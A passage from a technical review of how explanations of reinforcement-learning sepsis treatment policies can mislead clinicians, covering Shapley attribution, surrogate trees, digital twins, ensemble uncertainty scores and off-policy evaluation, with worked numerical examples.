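The policy ranks A first even though its estimates favour B on survival. A clinician who learned only that A had the higher value would probably assume that A was also better for survival. Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimum sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of components that shows why one action ranks above another. Here it needs both SOFA and lactate, because the SOFA advantage alone only cancels the survival deficit. An explainer that listed only those two advantages would omit the survival deficit, which is the fact most likely to change the clinician's mind.

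A component's name can also mislead. In medDreamer, the change in lactate passes through a function that levels off, so a rise of 3 units receives almost the same penalty as a rise of 6. A patient's "lactate component" is therefore a score from that formula, and two treatments with equal components may have very different predicted lactate levels.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divide the Q-value by time instead:

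Q(s, a) = O₀ + γ O₁ + γ² O₂ + …

Here O_h is the expected reward h steps from now. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) explains that this division is exact because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. A's lead of 0.02 might consist of a gain of 0.04 over the first eight hours and a loss of 0.02 after that. The same method can estimate the probability of an event at each future step, instead of the reward, such as the chance that blood pressure is below 65.

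Neither division explains much with the usual sepsis reward, which has one component and is given only at the end. Even with a richer reward, a network trained on the total doesn't store the parts, so the tool has to get them another way. Developers can train extra networks to estimate them or, as Kim and colleagues do for their water tanks, split the reward function and run a simulator. These estimates may not add up to the Q-value that the policy used, so the tool should also return the difference. If A's parts came to 0.57 instead of 0.62, for example, the unexplained 0.05 would be larger than the margin the clinician had asked about.

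### Which inputs moved the number

Feature attribution divides one of the policy's numbers among the inputs that produced it. The most common method uses *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out *i*. v(C) is the number the policy would produce if it had only the inputs in C. The second bracket is the change in that number when input *i* is added to C. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

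Suppose the policy had just two inputs, blood pressure and the volume of fluid given over the previous four hours. With neither input, A's Q-value is 0.50, its average over all patients. It is 0.58 with blood pressure alone, 0.56 with previous fluid alone, and 0.62 with both. Blood pressure adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.07. Previous fluid adds 0.06 or 0.04, so its Shapley value is 0.05. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.62.

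So blood pressure contributed most to A's Q-value, and an explainer might conclude that the policy chose A over B because of the patient's blood pressure. That needs the figures for B as well:

| | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Blood pressure | +0.07 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Previous fluid | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.60 | +0.02 |

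Blood pressure favoured B, but previous fluid put A ahead. Subtracting one treatment's Shapley values from the other's is valid because Shapley values are linear, so an input's share of a difference equals the difference between its shares. These figures don't apply to D, which the filter removed.

An attribution tool therefore has to report which quantity it divided among the inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an input's influence on the action, on the return that follows, and on a prediction of that return. They illustrate the last two with a game of noughts and crosses between perfect players, which always ends in a draw. In one position, the program must block its opponent's line or lose. The opponent's two marks have the largest influence on the return, because the program might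 not block if it couldn't see them. Yet every square contributes zero to the position's predicted value, because the prediction is a draw whatever the board looks like. An attribution of predicted value can therefore miss the information that decides the move.

Another choice is how the tool removes an input, since a neural network can't run with one missing. One option is to fill the gap with values from patients who match this one on the remaining inputs, but this can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. If a policy reads systolic pressure but not mean pressure, mean pressure still gets credit because it helps to predict systolic pressure, and it would be false to say that the policy used it. The other option is to draw the missing values from all patients. This gives unused inputs no credit, but it can create impossible states, such as one patient's systolic pressure of 80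 with another's diastolic pressure of 95. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the matched version because the policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, but they acknowledge that the choice may depend on the user.

The formula uses about 275 billion sets of inputs to calculate the shares of all 38 features in Sun and Tang's policy, so a tool has to estimate the shares from a sample. Beechey and colleagues describe a minesweeper game with 16 inputs as near the limit for exact calculation.

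Attributions from any method describe the policy, not the patient's physiology. The calculation changes entries in the policy's input and records how the output changes. It can show that low blood pressure raised the Q-value of A by 0.07, but evidence from patients is needed to show that low blood pressure is damaging the kidneys or that the patient needs A because the pressure is low. Doctors tend to give more fluid to sicker patients, so a network can learn to associate a large previous dose with severe illness. The dose would then have a large Shapley value even if it had done the patient no harm.

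### Decision trees that imitate the policy

A surrogate replaces the policy with something easier to read, usually a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to reach a treatment. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes two ways to build one. The tree can learn to copy the policy's choices, but then it contains no values and can't give A's margin over B. It can also learn to estimate the Q-values and pick the treatment with the highest, but then errors of little more than 0.01 in the estimates for A and B can reverse their order.

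In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles (2025) trained Q-networks to recommend sepsis treatments, using intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They then distilled the networks into shallow trees. Clinician agreement, the share of cases in which the network picks the treatment the clinician gave, rose from 0.231 for the basic network to 0.906 for one that also learned to imitate clinicians. Fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree picks the same treatment as the network, was at least 0.998. An explainer that reported 99.8% as the tree's agreement with clinicians would be wrong. The higher clinician agreement is expected from a network trained partly to imitate clinicians, and it doesn't show that the treatments are better.

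Fidelity is an average over test cases, so common cases dominate it. If a policy withheld treatment in 90% of states, a tree that always answered "no treatment" would score 0.90 but be wrong for every patient the policy would treat. Reporting fidelity separately for each treatment would reveal this. For an individual patient, the tool can run both the policy and the tree, and withhold the tree's answer if they disagree.

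Even when the tree and the network both recommend A, they may reach it in different ways. For example, the tree might split on whether SOFA is above 10, while the network responds mainly to lactate, which tends to be high in the same patients. The explainer can say that a tree with a given fidelity recommends A because SOFA is above 10, but it would be guessing if it said the policy chose A for that reason.

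A tree can also be too large for anyone to review as a whole. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which concerns groups of cooperating agents and not medicine, trees with a maximum depth of 15 had about 1,800 decision points each, although a single decision involves at most 15 questions.

### Simulated courses in a digital twin

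A *rollout* is a simulated course of illness. The tool gives the digital twin the patient's history and a treatment, and the twin predicts the next state. The tool then adds this prediction to the history, supplies the next treatment, and repeats for as many steps as the clinician wants. The request has to include a rule for the later treatments, because "give A now" doesn't determine the dose four hours from now.

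In the twin of Qin and colleagues, each step follows this formula:

next state = clip( current state + 0.05 × tanh( f(history, treatments) ), 0, 1 )

Every measurement is on a scale from 0 to 1, and f is the trained network. The tanh function squeezes the network's output to between −1 and 1, and clip keeps the result on the scale. No measurement can therefore move by more than 0.05 in one step. Qin and colleagues chose this limit for stability, but it means that a fall in blood pressure from 0.5 to 0.3 takes at least four steps, even though real patients can collapse abruptly. If a clinician asks whether the pressure might drop suddenly after a change of drug, the rollout will always show a gradual decline. It is correct to report that the twin predicts a gradual fall, but not that the pressure will fall gradually, because the formula rules out a sudden fall.

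The system runs five twins and averages their predictions. If some predict a rise and others a fall, the average can be a flat line that none of them predicted. Errors also build up over a rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Ruggeri and colleagues give this as one reason to estimate the outcome at each future step directly rather than simulating the course. A favourable rollout also does not independently confirm a favourable Q-value, because the twins and the policy learned from the same records.

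Comparing a digital twin with patient records can't establish that the twin is correct. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a twin as correct if its simulated patients have the same range of outcomes that real patients would have under each course of treatment. Because doctors may have chosen treatments based partly on signs they didn't record, even an unlimited number of records would not show what the other treatments would have done.

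Records can, however, show that a twin is wrong. The method calculates the range of possible average outcomes under a treatment by assuming first the lowest and then the highest plausible outcome for everyone who received something else. Suppose 55% of similar patients received treatment B, and their blood pressure afterwards averaged 70, on a plausible range of 50 to 100. The overall average under B would be 61 if the other 45% would all have had a pressure of 50, and 83.5 if they would all have had 100. A twin that predicts an average of 90 under B is therefore wrong, leaving aside sampling error. A prediction of 75 is within the range but could still be off by several points.

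For D, which only 1% of patients received, the same calculation gives a range of 50.2 to 99.7, so almost any prediction passes. The shortage of data that led the filter to remove D also makes a rollout of D nearly impossible to refute. A clinician who asks "what if we gave D?" will get a curve as smooth as the one for B, so the tool should return the behaviour probability alongside the curve.

Cornish and colleagues applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared 26,115 simulated courses with the first four hours of intensive care for 11,094 sepsis patients, using the 25-cell treatment grid. After correcting for the number of tests, they found errors in ten physiological quantities, including blood chloride and skin temperature, which Pulse put too low, and sodium and glucose, which it put too high. The test rejected only 2 of 154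 hypotheses about systolic blood pressure, which leaves Pulse's accuracy there uncertain. They also found that comparing simulations directly with the records can mislead. In one pair of cases, the simulated average was closer to the recorded one in the case where the test proved Pulse wrong.

Pulse is built from physiological equations, while the twins in the treatment systems are learned, so these particular errors don't carry over to those twins. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports that people already use Pulse for what-if questions about ventilator safety. The paper locates the errors from the sepsis test mainly in electrolyte, metabolic, acid-base and skin outputs. An explainer could use a list of this kind to report a simulated heart rate but leave out a simulated sodium level.

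### Formal verification and what it found in a sepsis policy

*Probabilistic model checking*, a form of formal verification, covers all possible courses, whereas a rollout samples a few. It uses a policy and a table of the probabilities of moving between states under each treatment to calculate the exact probability that a precisely stated property holds, such as "the patient eventually survives".

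*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, February 2026) applied this to ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. The benchmark has 716 clinical states and the usual 25 treatments. Each state is the centre of a cluster of similar patients described by 47 features. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The COOL-MC tool connects a trained policy to a model checker. It also labels the states with clinical terms, so a user can ask about "low blood pressure" rather than state 312.

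Gross first calculated the limits of what any policy could achieve. The best possible survival probability is 0.8751 and the worst is 0.633, so treatment matters a good deal in this model. Other outcomes are often unavoidable. Under every policy, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state with low blood pressure (the lowest quarter of states), and at least 44.3% through one with a high SOFA score. If an explainer wrote that the recommended treatment would prevent low blood pressure, the model checker could be used to show that no policy in the benchmark reliably does.

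He then trained a neural network to copy the optimal policy that the model checker had found. He continued training it with reinforcement learning, while a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The resulting policy reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751. At some point, it gives 54% of patients the highest dose of fluid without vasopressors, and it gives about 10% the highest dose of both.

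The benchmark's own measure showed no problem with this policy. Gross tested which inputs it depended on by setting the network's connections from each one to zero in turn and recalculating the survival probability. Removing the total fluid given over the previous four hours caused the largest drop. As a cross-check, he shuffled the values of each feature between states and recorded how the choice of treatment changed. Previous fluid was the most important feature in 93.4% of states, and every patient in the model passes through at least one such state. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, largely regardless of how the patient's organs are doing. That works in the benchmark, where past doses and clinical condition are correlated, but it could fail in a hospital where they aren't.

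Two methods both give good evidence that the network depends on past dosing, but the reason for this dependence is less certain. The optimal policy that the network copied uses state numbers, not clinical features. The network therefore had to learn which of the 47 features identify each state, and previous fluid may simply have been useful for that. Removing an input also has a problem that Beechey and colleagues describe. A network does not necessarily process a zero as a missing value, so part of the drop in survival may come from testing it on patient data unlike any in its training set. Shuffling avoids the zeros but also creates improbable combinations of features.

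Both readings have the same consequence for an explainer. Suppose this policy recommends the highest dose of fluid for a patient with low blood pressure. An explanation that cites the blood pressure would satisfy most doctors but would probably be wrong about why the policy recommended that dose. A tool can reveal this error if it reports how much each input influenced the recommendation, but not if it returns only the recommendation and its Q-value.

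Model checking gives exact results about the table of probabilities, not about patients. The table comes from treatment between 2001 and 2012, and grouping patients into 716 states discards much of what distinguishes them. The method also can't check policies that depend on a patient's history unless the developer adds that history to the state. A verified result should be stated as "in this model, under this policy, 87.5% of patients survive". The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

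## What tools can report about the policy's uncertainty

A clinician who asks how sure the policy is about a treatment may have one of several doubts, and a number that resolves one doubt may be irrelevant to another.

| The clinician's doubt | What a tool can return |
|---|---|
| The patient may do badly even on the right treatment | The predicted distribution of outcomes |
| The records hold few cases of this treatment | The number of similar cases, and ensemble disagreement |
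| Another treatment may be just as good | The margin over the runner-up, and how it varies between networks |
| This patient is unlike those in the records | The distance to the nearest recorded states |
| The policy may be no better than usual care | Off-policy evaluation and, if there has been one, a trial |

More records would reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. They would make the estimate more precise for a treatment that clinicians rarely gave. But a patient can still die on the best treatment, and more records would give no reason to choose between two equally good treatments.

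For an unfamiliar patient, a clinician can't interpret a distance of 3.1 to the nearest recorded states without a comparison, such as the fact that 98% of patients held back from training had closer neighbours. Ensemble disagreement can't replace this check, because the networks in the ensemble can agree about a patient unlike any in their training data.

### Chance in the outcome

A Q-value is an average return, so it doesn't show how much outcomes vary. Suppose half the patients on one treatment have a return of 0.2 and the other half have a return of 1.0, while everyone on another treatment has a return of 0.6. Both treatments have a Q-value of 0.6, but a patient's return is uncertain only on the first. *Distributional reinforcement learning* would show this difference because its networks predict how likely each possible return is, not just the average.

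If the reward depends only on survival and there is no discounting, the distribution adds nothing, because the Q-value already gives the chance of survival. A distribution is more useful when the reward has several parts, as in the example with survival, SOFA and lactate.

The spread of a predicted distribution shows how much outcomes vary by chance, but not how uncertain the network is because it has seen little data. A distributional network that has learned from a single case of a treatment may still return a narrow, smooth curve for it, so a tool that reports the curve also has to report how many cases the network learned it from.

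### Disagreement among five networks

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that learn the same task from the same records but start from different random settings. Training brings their Q-values closer together where the records contain many cases, but leaves more of the initial differences where there are few, so a wide spread suggests that the records contain few relevant cases.

Qin and colleagues reduce the spread among five networks to one number per patient. For each treatment *a*, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five Q-values, and then the *coefficient of variation*, which is the spread as a fraction of the mean:

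CV(a) = σ(a) / ( |μ(a)| + ε )

Here ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ in the 2026 version, that prevents division by zero. The patient's uncertainty score is

u = tanh( largest CV(a) among all treatments )

and the system asks for an expert's input when u exceeds 0.2.

In the example from the previous section, the five networks might give these Q-values:

| | Network 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
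|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.079 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.381 | 0.544 |

D has the largest CV, which gives a score of tanh(0.544), or about 0.50, well over the threshold. But the support filter had already removed D, so the warning concerns a treatment that the policy could not recommend. An explainer that received only the score would probably tell the clinician that the policy is unsure about A.

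If the score covered only the treatments that passed the filter, it would be tanh(0.102), or about 0.10, and would not trigger an alarm. Yet the choice between A and B is very close. Subtracting B's Q-value from A's within each network gives −0.12, −0.05, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.16. A has the higher Q-value in three networks and B in two, and the standard deviation of these differences is 0.11, more than five times the average margin of 0.02.

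The means and standard deviations alone cannot show this. If B's five values ran in the opposite order, from 0.54 up to 0.66, its mean, standard deviation and CV would be unchanged, but four networks would rank A above B and the other would have a tie. To report a near tie, the tool has to compare the treatments within each network and return the result, such as "three of five networks rank A above B".

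The alarm about D would make sense in live use, when the system drops the filter and recommends D, because the score of 0.50 would then reflect serious disagreement about the recommended treatment. An explainer can't interpret the score without knowing which rule produced the recommendation and which treatment produced the maximum. On a grid of 25 treatments, many of them rare in any given state, the maximum will often come from a treatment that nobody is considering.

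The tanh function doesn't affect which patients trigger an alarm. It preserves the order of CV values, so a score above 0.2 corresponds to a CV above 0.203. It also keeps the score between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability, but a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the policy has a 50% chance of being wrong.

### When the score breaks down

Because the formula divides by the mean, it becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. Suppose every Q-value in the table were 0.60 lower. The treatments would keep their order, the margin between A and B would still be 0.02, and the networks would disagree as much as before. But B's mean would be zero, and its CV would be 0.047 divided by 10⁻⁸, or about 4.7 million. The score would be 1.00 even without D. If every Q-value were 10 higher instead, D's CV would fall to about 0.04 and the system would raise no alarm.

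Mean Q-values near zero are plausible in this system because the rewards are standardised, so a patient who does about as well as average can have a return close to zero. Comparing the spread with the margin between treatments would give a more stable measure, because adding the same constant to every Q-value changes neither.

The system also has a fallback for a batch-constrained policy without an ensemble. Qin and colleagues give this formula in the 2026 version:

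u = Var(s) / (largest Var(s) in the dataset)

where s is the patient's state. The system compares the result with the same threshold of 0.2. Read literally, Var(s) measures how much the entries in one patient's state differ from each other. On their scale from 0 to 1, a patient with every measurement at 0.9 would score zero, as would a patient with every measurement at 0.5, although the simulator treats 0.5 as the healthy target. The formula contains no Q-value and no treatment, so it would return the same score for a good policy and a terrible one. A tool that returns u should therefore state which formula it used, because the explainer can't tell from the number.

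In the experiments, the system asked for expert input in 13.1% of the synthetic cases and 39.9% of the ovarian cancer cases. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher rate to real clinical uncertainty, but the rate measures only how often the score crossed the threshold. Testing whether the system flagged the right patients would require comparing the quality of its recommendations in flagged and unflagged cases. The "expert" was a trained outcome model that answered automatically.

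The 2026 paper names three functions for the language model, and none of them returns the uncertainty score or the five Q-values behind it. The printed report gives a confidence level with the recommendation, so a clinician may well ask what that level means. The explainer would need another function to answer.

### A gap between two value estimates

R-LLMC uses a different signal, the disagreement between two estimates of a treatment's value. In this sepsis system by Pei and colleagues, a language model proposes treatments and a numerical network chooses among them. The numerical part has three networks, each with two outputs, or *heads*, that separately estimate the Q-value of every treatment. The system averages the three first heads and the three second heads. It uses the lower average as the treatment's value and the difference between the averages as the disagreement.

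The gap between the two averages can be zero even when the networks disagree. If the first heads of three networks return 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 and their second heads return 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, both averages are 0.60. Averaging hides the differences among the networks, so an explainer would be wrong to report a gap of zero as "all the estimates agree".

Pei and colleagues set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the gaps for treatments that clinicians gave to patients in a validation set, so a quarter of those treatments exceed it. For each recommendation, the language model proposes eight candidates, which may include repeats, and the system picks the highest-valued one below the cut-off. If every candidate exceeds the cut-off, the system picks the highest-valued candidate regardless. A recommendation from R-LLMC may therefore not have passed the disagreement test, and a tool would have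 to report whether this fallback applied.

Unlike Qin and colleagues' score, the gap applies to each treatment separately and affects which one the system recommends. Pei and colleagues call it a ranking signal and say it is neither calibrated uncertainty nor a probability that the treatment is safe. In a version of their system where a purely numerical model makes the proposals, the cut-off lowered the policy's estimated value from 0.769 to 0.711, so they describe it as a conservative option and not as a source of benefit. The model that writes R-LLMC's rationales receives neither the gap nor the values.

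### Agreement and calibration

Networks can all agree on a wrong value because they learn from the same records, with the same definition of the patient's state and the same reward. An error in any of these affects every network. If doctors chose doses partly on signs they didn't record, every network will inherit the same bias, and more records of the same kind will make the networks agree more closely on the wrong value. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes this kind of problem as likely in the MIMIC-III sepsis data, because treatment decisions probably relied on information that the database doesn't contain.

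An ensemble also doesn't measure the effect of design choices that all its members share. For example, Gottesman and colleagues found instability when they repeated the clustering of patients, but five networks that share one clustering would show none of it.

The records may also contain less information about treatment effects than their number suggests. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict changes in the severity of sepsis, with and without information about what the clinicians did. In their preliminary results, adding the clinicians' actions did not significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that clinicians may treat similar patients too uniformly for the data to reveal the effects of different treatments.

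A clinician could take a stated probability at face value if it were *calibrated*. A forecast is calibrated if, of the patients it gives an 80% chance of survival, about 80% survive. The ensemble score and the gap in R-LLMC are not probabilities of any event, so they can't be calibrated in this sense. Similarly, if three of five networks prefer A, that doesn't mean A has a 60% chance of being better.

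A developer can still test whether disagreement between the networks is informative. They would sort recorded decisions by how much the networks disagreed about the treatment the clinician gave, then check whether the Q-values were further from the patients' actual returns when disagreement was high. This works for B, which clinicians gave in 55% of similar states. They gave D in only 1%, so there would be hardly any outcomes to compare with, although a reliable warning matters most for D. A good result would apply to the patients whom clinicians chose for each treatment, but not necessarily to everyone else.

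### Estimating the policy's value from old records

A clinician may accept that the networks agree about A and still doubt that the policy is any good. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of patients whom clinicians treated by their own judgment to try to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy.

One method, *importance sampling*, gives each patient history a weight. At each step, it divides the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment by the behaviour policy's probability of giving it, and then multiplies these ratios over the whole history:

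w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is the average of w times the return, so histories that are more likely under π than under b get more weight.

If a policy always gives the same treatment in a given state, it assigns every other treatment a probability of zero, so a single step where the clinician chose differently reduces the weight of the whole history to zero. Suppose clinicians gave the policy's preferred treatment half the time at every step, independently of earlier steps. Over 13 steps, the average length in the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, only one history in 8,192 would match throughout, or about two of their 19,275 patients, each with a weight of 8,192.

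With so few matches, estimates vary enormously. The ordinary importance-sampling estimates of Gottesman and colleagues varied by many orders of magnitude more than the range of possible true values, which was −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* uses this method to compare a policy with clinicians' decisions in 6,928 patients. *medR* describes the weighted method as unbiased, but Riachi and colleagues point out that it is biased. For example, if only one patient's history has a nonzero weight and that patient survived, the estimate is the return for survival, however bad the policy is.

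The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. With weights of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5.

R-LLMC is an example of how much the effective sample size can change the reading of a result. Pei and colleagues report that its estimated value exceeded that of clinicians by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, on a scale where survival scores 1 and death −1. There were 500 test patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had about two thirds of the total weight. A numerical model that only imitated clinicians also had a low effective sample size, 2.46, because small departures from the estimated behaviour policy multiply over a stay. The 95% interval for R-LLMC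 treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them. In a second hospital, the estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

Their estimate comes from a *doubly robust* method, which predicts the policy's value with a model and then corrects the prediction with weighted data from the records. The model comes from *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a new network to predict returns under one fixed policy instead of searching for the best treatment. The uncorrected prediction, which Pei and colleagues also report, favours R-LLMC too, but it adds less support than an independent estimate would because both estimates use the same model. In the same table, the doubly robust estimate for a policy that picks treatments at random is −1.498, although no policy can score below −1.

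The policy's own Q-values are even worse evidence of its benefit. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), which concerns drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, not sepsis, reports direct Q-value estimates between 5 and 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. If a clinician asks whether the policy improves survival, an explainer with access only to the Q-values has no good evidence to offer.

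Which policy looks best can depend on the evaluation method. Gottesman and colleagues compared a learned sepsis policy with clinicians, random treatment and no treatment. One doubly robust estimate seemed to favour the learned policy, but the advantage disappeared with a method that didn't use a model. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. In some of them, random baselines beat the learned policies. The results varied with the evaluation measure and the problem setup.

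According to Riachi and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues learned a policy for each of 500 clusterings of the patients and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound. The best of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the final estimate needs to come from patients whose data were not used to choose the policy.

All these methods work poorly for unusual recommendations. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) note that standard methods can't reliably estimate the value of treatments that rarely appear in the data. They discuss a proposed remedy that adds annotations describing how patients might have fared on treatments they didn't receive. These can fill gaps in the data, but the estimate then depends on the annotations' quality.

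### A better score without a better treatment

Off-policy evaluation can also fail when the effective sample is large, because it only estimates how well a policy scores on the chosen reward. Rhee trained policies on 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals, with a reward based mainly on disability three months later. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, too small for importance sampling, so the main results use fitted Q evaluation.

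The learned policy seemed to outperform the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This result also passed a standard sensitivity check, the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for it.

Disability at three months depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from pre-treatment information, and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With the penalty adjusted in the same way, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Most of the apparent improvement had come from the severity of the strokes. Rhee treats the adjustment as a stress test, not a measure of the true treatment effect, but the result is a good reason to distrust the original figure.

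An explainer also has to avoid comparing policies whose rewards differ. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls such comparisons ill-posed. A value of 0.70 under one reward can't be called better than 0.62 under another, because the two are on different scales, like Fahrenheit and Celsius.

### Lower mortality where clinicians agreed

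An older and more intuitive argument for a policy is that patients survived more often when their clinicians' treatment happened to match its recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and the actual dose. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero. The paper presented this as a sign that the policy might be valid.

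This doesn't follow. Suppose a policy never recommends a vasopressor, and the drug reduces mortality among severely ill patients from 60% to 40% but doesn't affect mortality among the others, 5% of whom die.

| Patients | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, no vasopressor (agrees with policy) | 700 | 35 |
| Severely ill, no vasopressor (agrees) | 10 | 6 |
| Mildly ill, vasopressor (disagrees) | 100 | 5 |
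| Severely ill, vasopressor (disagrees) | 190 | 76 |

When clinicians agreed with the policy, 41 of 710 patients (6%) died, compared with 81 of 290 (28%) when they disagreed. Following the policy would kill many of the severely ill, even though these figures make it look excellent. Gottesman and colleagues criticised this kind of plot and, for comparison, also drew it for a random policy and a no-treatment policy.

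Related measures are still in use. *medR* reports how often its policy matches the clinicians' treatment of patients who survived, and takes high agreement as a sign of safe and effective behaviour. But a policy that copied clinicians would also score well, even though it would repeat their decisions for the patients who died. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses regression to relate disagreement with the policy to outcomes such as hospital mortality and the time until shock resolves. Regression can adjust for recorded severity, which would correct the invented example, but not for reasons that nobody recorded.

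One such reason is a decision to stop active treatment. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, clinicians may withdraw vasopressors. If the data don't label that decision, the withdrawal looks like an ordinary dose reduction. A policy that learns to imitate it may recommend withdrawing the drug from other very sick patients, and a measure of agreement with clinicians would reward the imitation. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard measures, including fitted Q evaluation, can't detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes an audit that changes a patient's recorded physiology in controlled ways and compares the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. The audit can expose a policy that lowers the vasopressor dose as blood pressure falls, but passing it would not show that the policy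 improves survival.

The estimate of a policy's average performance is the same for every patient, so a tool can return a fixed record of it with the evaluation method, the patients included, the reward, the effective sample size and the uncertainty interval. The language model can quote that record when a clinician asks whether the policy works, but it shouldn't use it to express confidence in a single recommendation, because a policy could be better than usual care on average and still recommend the wrong treatment for a particular patient.

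### Turning the numbers into words

An explainer with all these figures can still mislead through its wording. The available evidence comes from general question answering. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or short trivia questions. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

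People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then had the models write explanations with low, medium or high confidence and at three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, readers' estimates came closer to that confidence, and readers became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

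The participants were laypeople judging older models, and an intensive-care doctor may read a dosing explanation more critically. Still, the effect of length is a reason to be wary of long answers. Qin and colleagues' system allows up to 1,200 words, which leaves room for accurate but irrelevant detail about the patient. The uncertainty should come early, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' modified explanations.

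Matching the wording to a number helps only if the number measures what the words suggest. Steyvers and colleagues had a probability that an answer was correct, which they could check against known answers. The ensemble score is not such a probability. If software labelled every score below 0.2 "high confidence", the explainer would describe the choice of A as highly confident once D was excluded from the calculation, even though two of the five networks prefer B.

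It is safer for the explainer to state what the tool counted or compared. For the running example, it could write: "A and B are nearly tied. Three of the five networks rank A higher and two rank B higher. Clinicians gave A in about 8% of similar cases and B in 55%." A clinician can check each of those statements, and none requires the explainer to decide what "confident" means. The explainer also needs to specify what is "likely" or "uncertain". "The outcome is uncertain" could refer to the patient's chance of dying, the small number of cases, or the tie with B. A clinician might respond to the first by watching the patient more closely, to the second by distrusting the estimate, and to the third by choosing B.

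## Explanations written without access to the policy's values

An explainer can state that three of five networks rank A above B only if a tool has returned the networks' Q-values. Several published systems write explanations without such a tool. Their language models work from other material:

| Design | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The patient's state, the chosen treatment and passages from a medical knowledge base |
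| Rationale after selection | The patient's recent history and the chosen treatment |
| Distillation | The patient's state, from which it produces both the dose and the explanation |
| Decision path | The chosen action and the tests that a surrogate tree applied to reach it |

None of them receives Q-values, support or ensemble disagreement, which limits what their explanations can truthfully claim.

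### Passages retrieved for the chosen treatment

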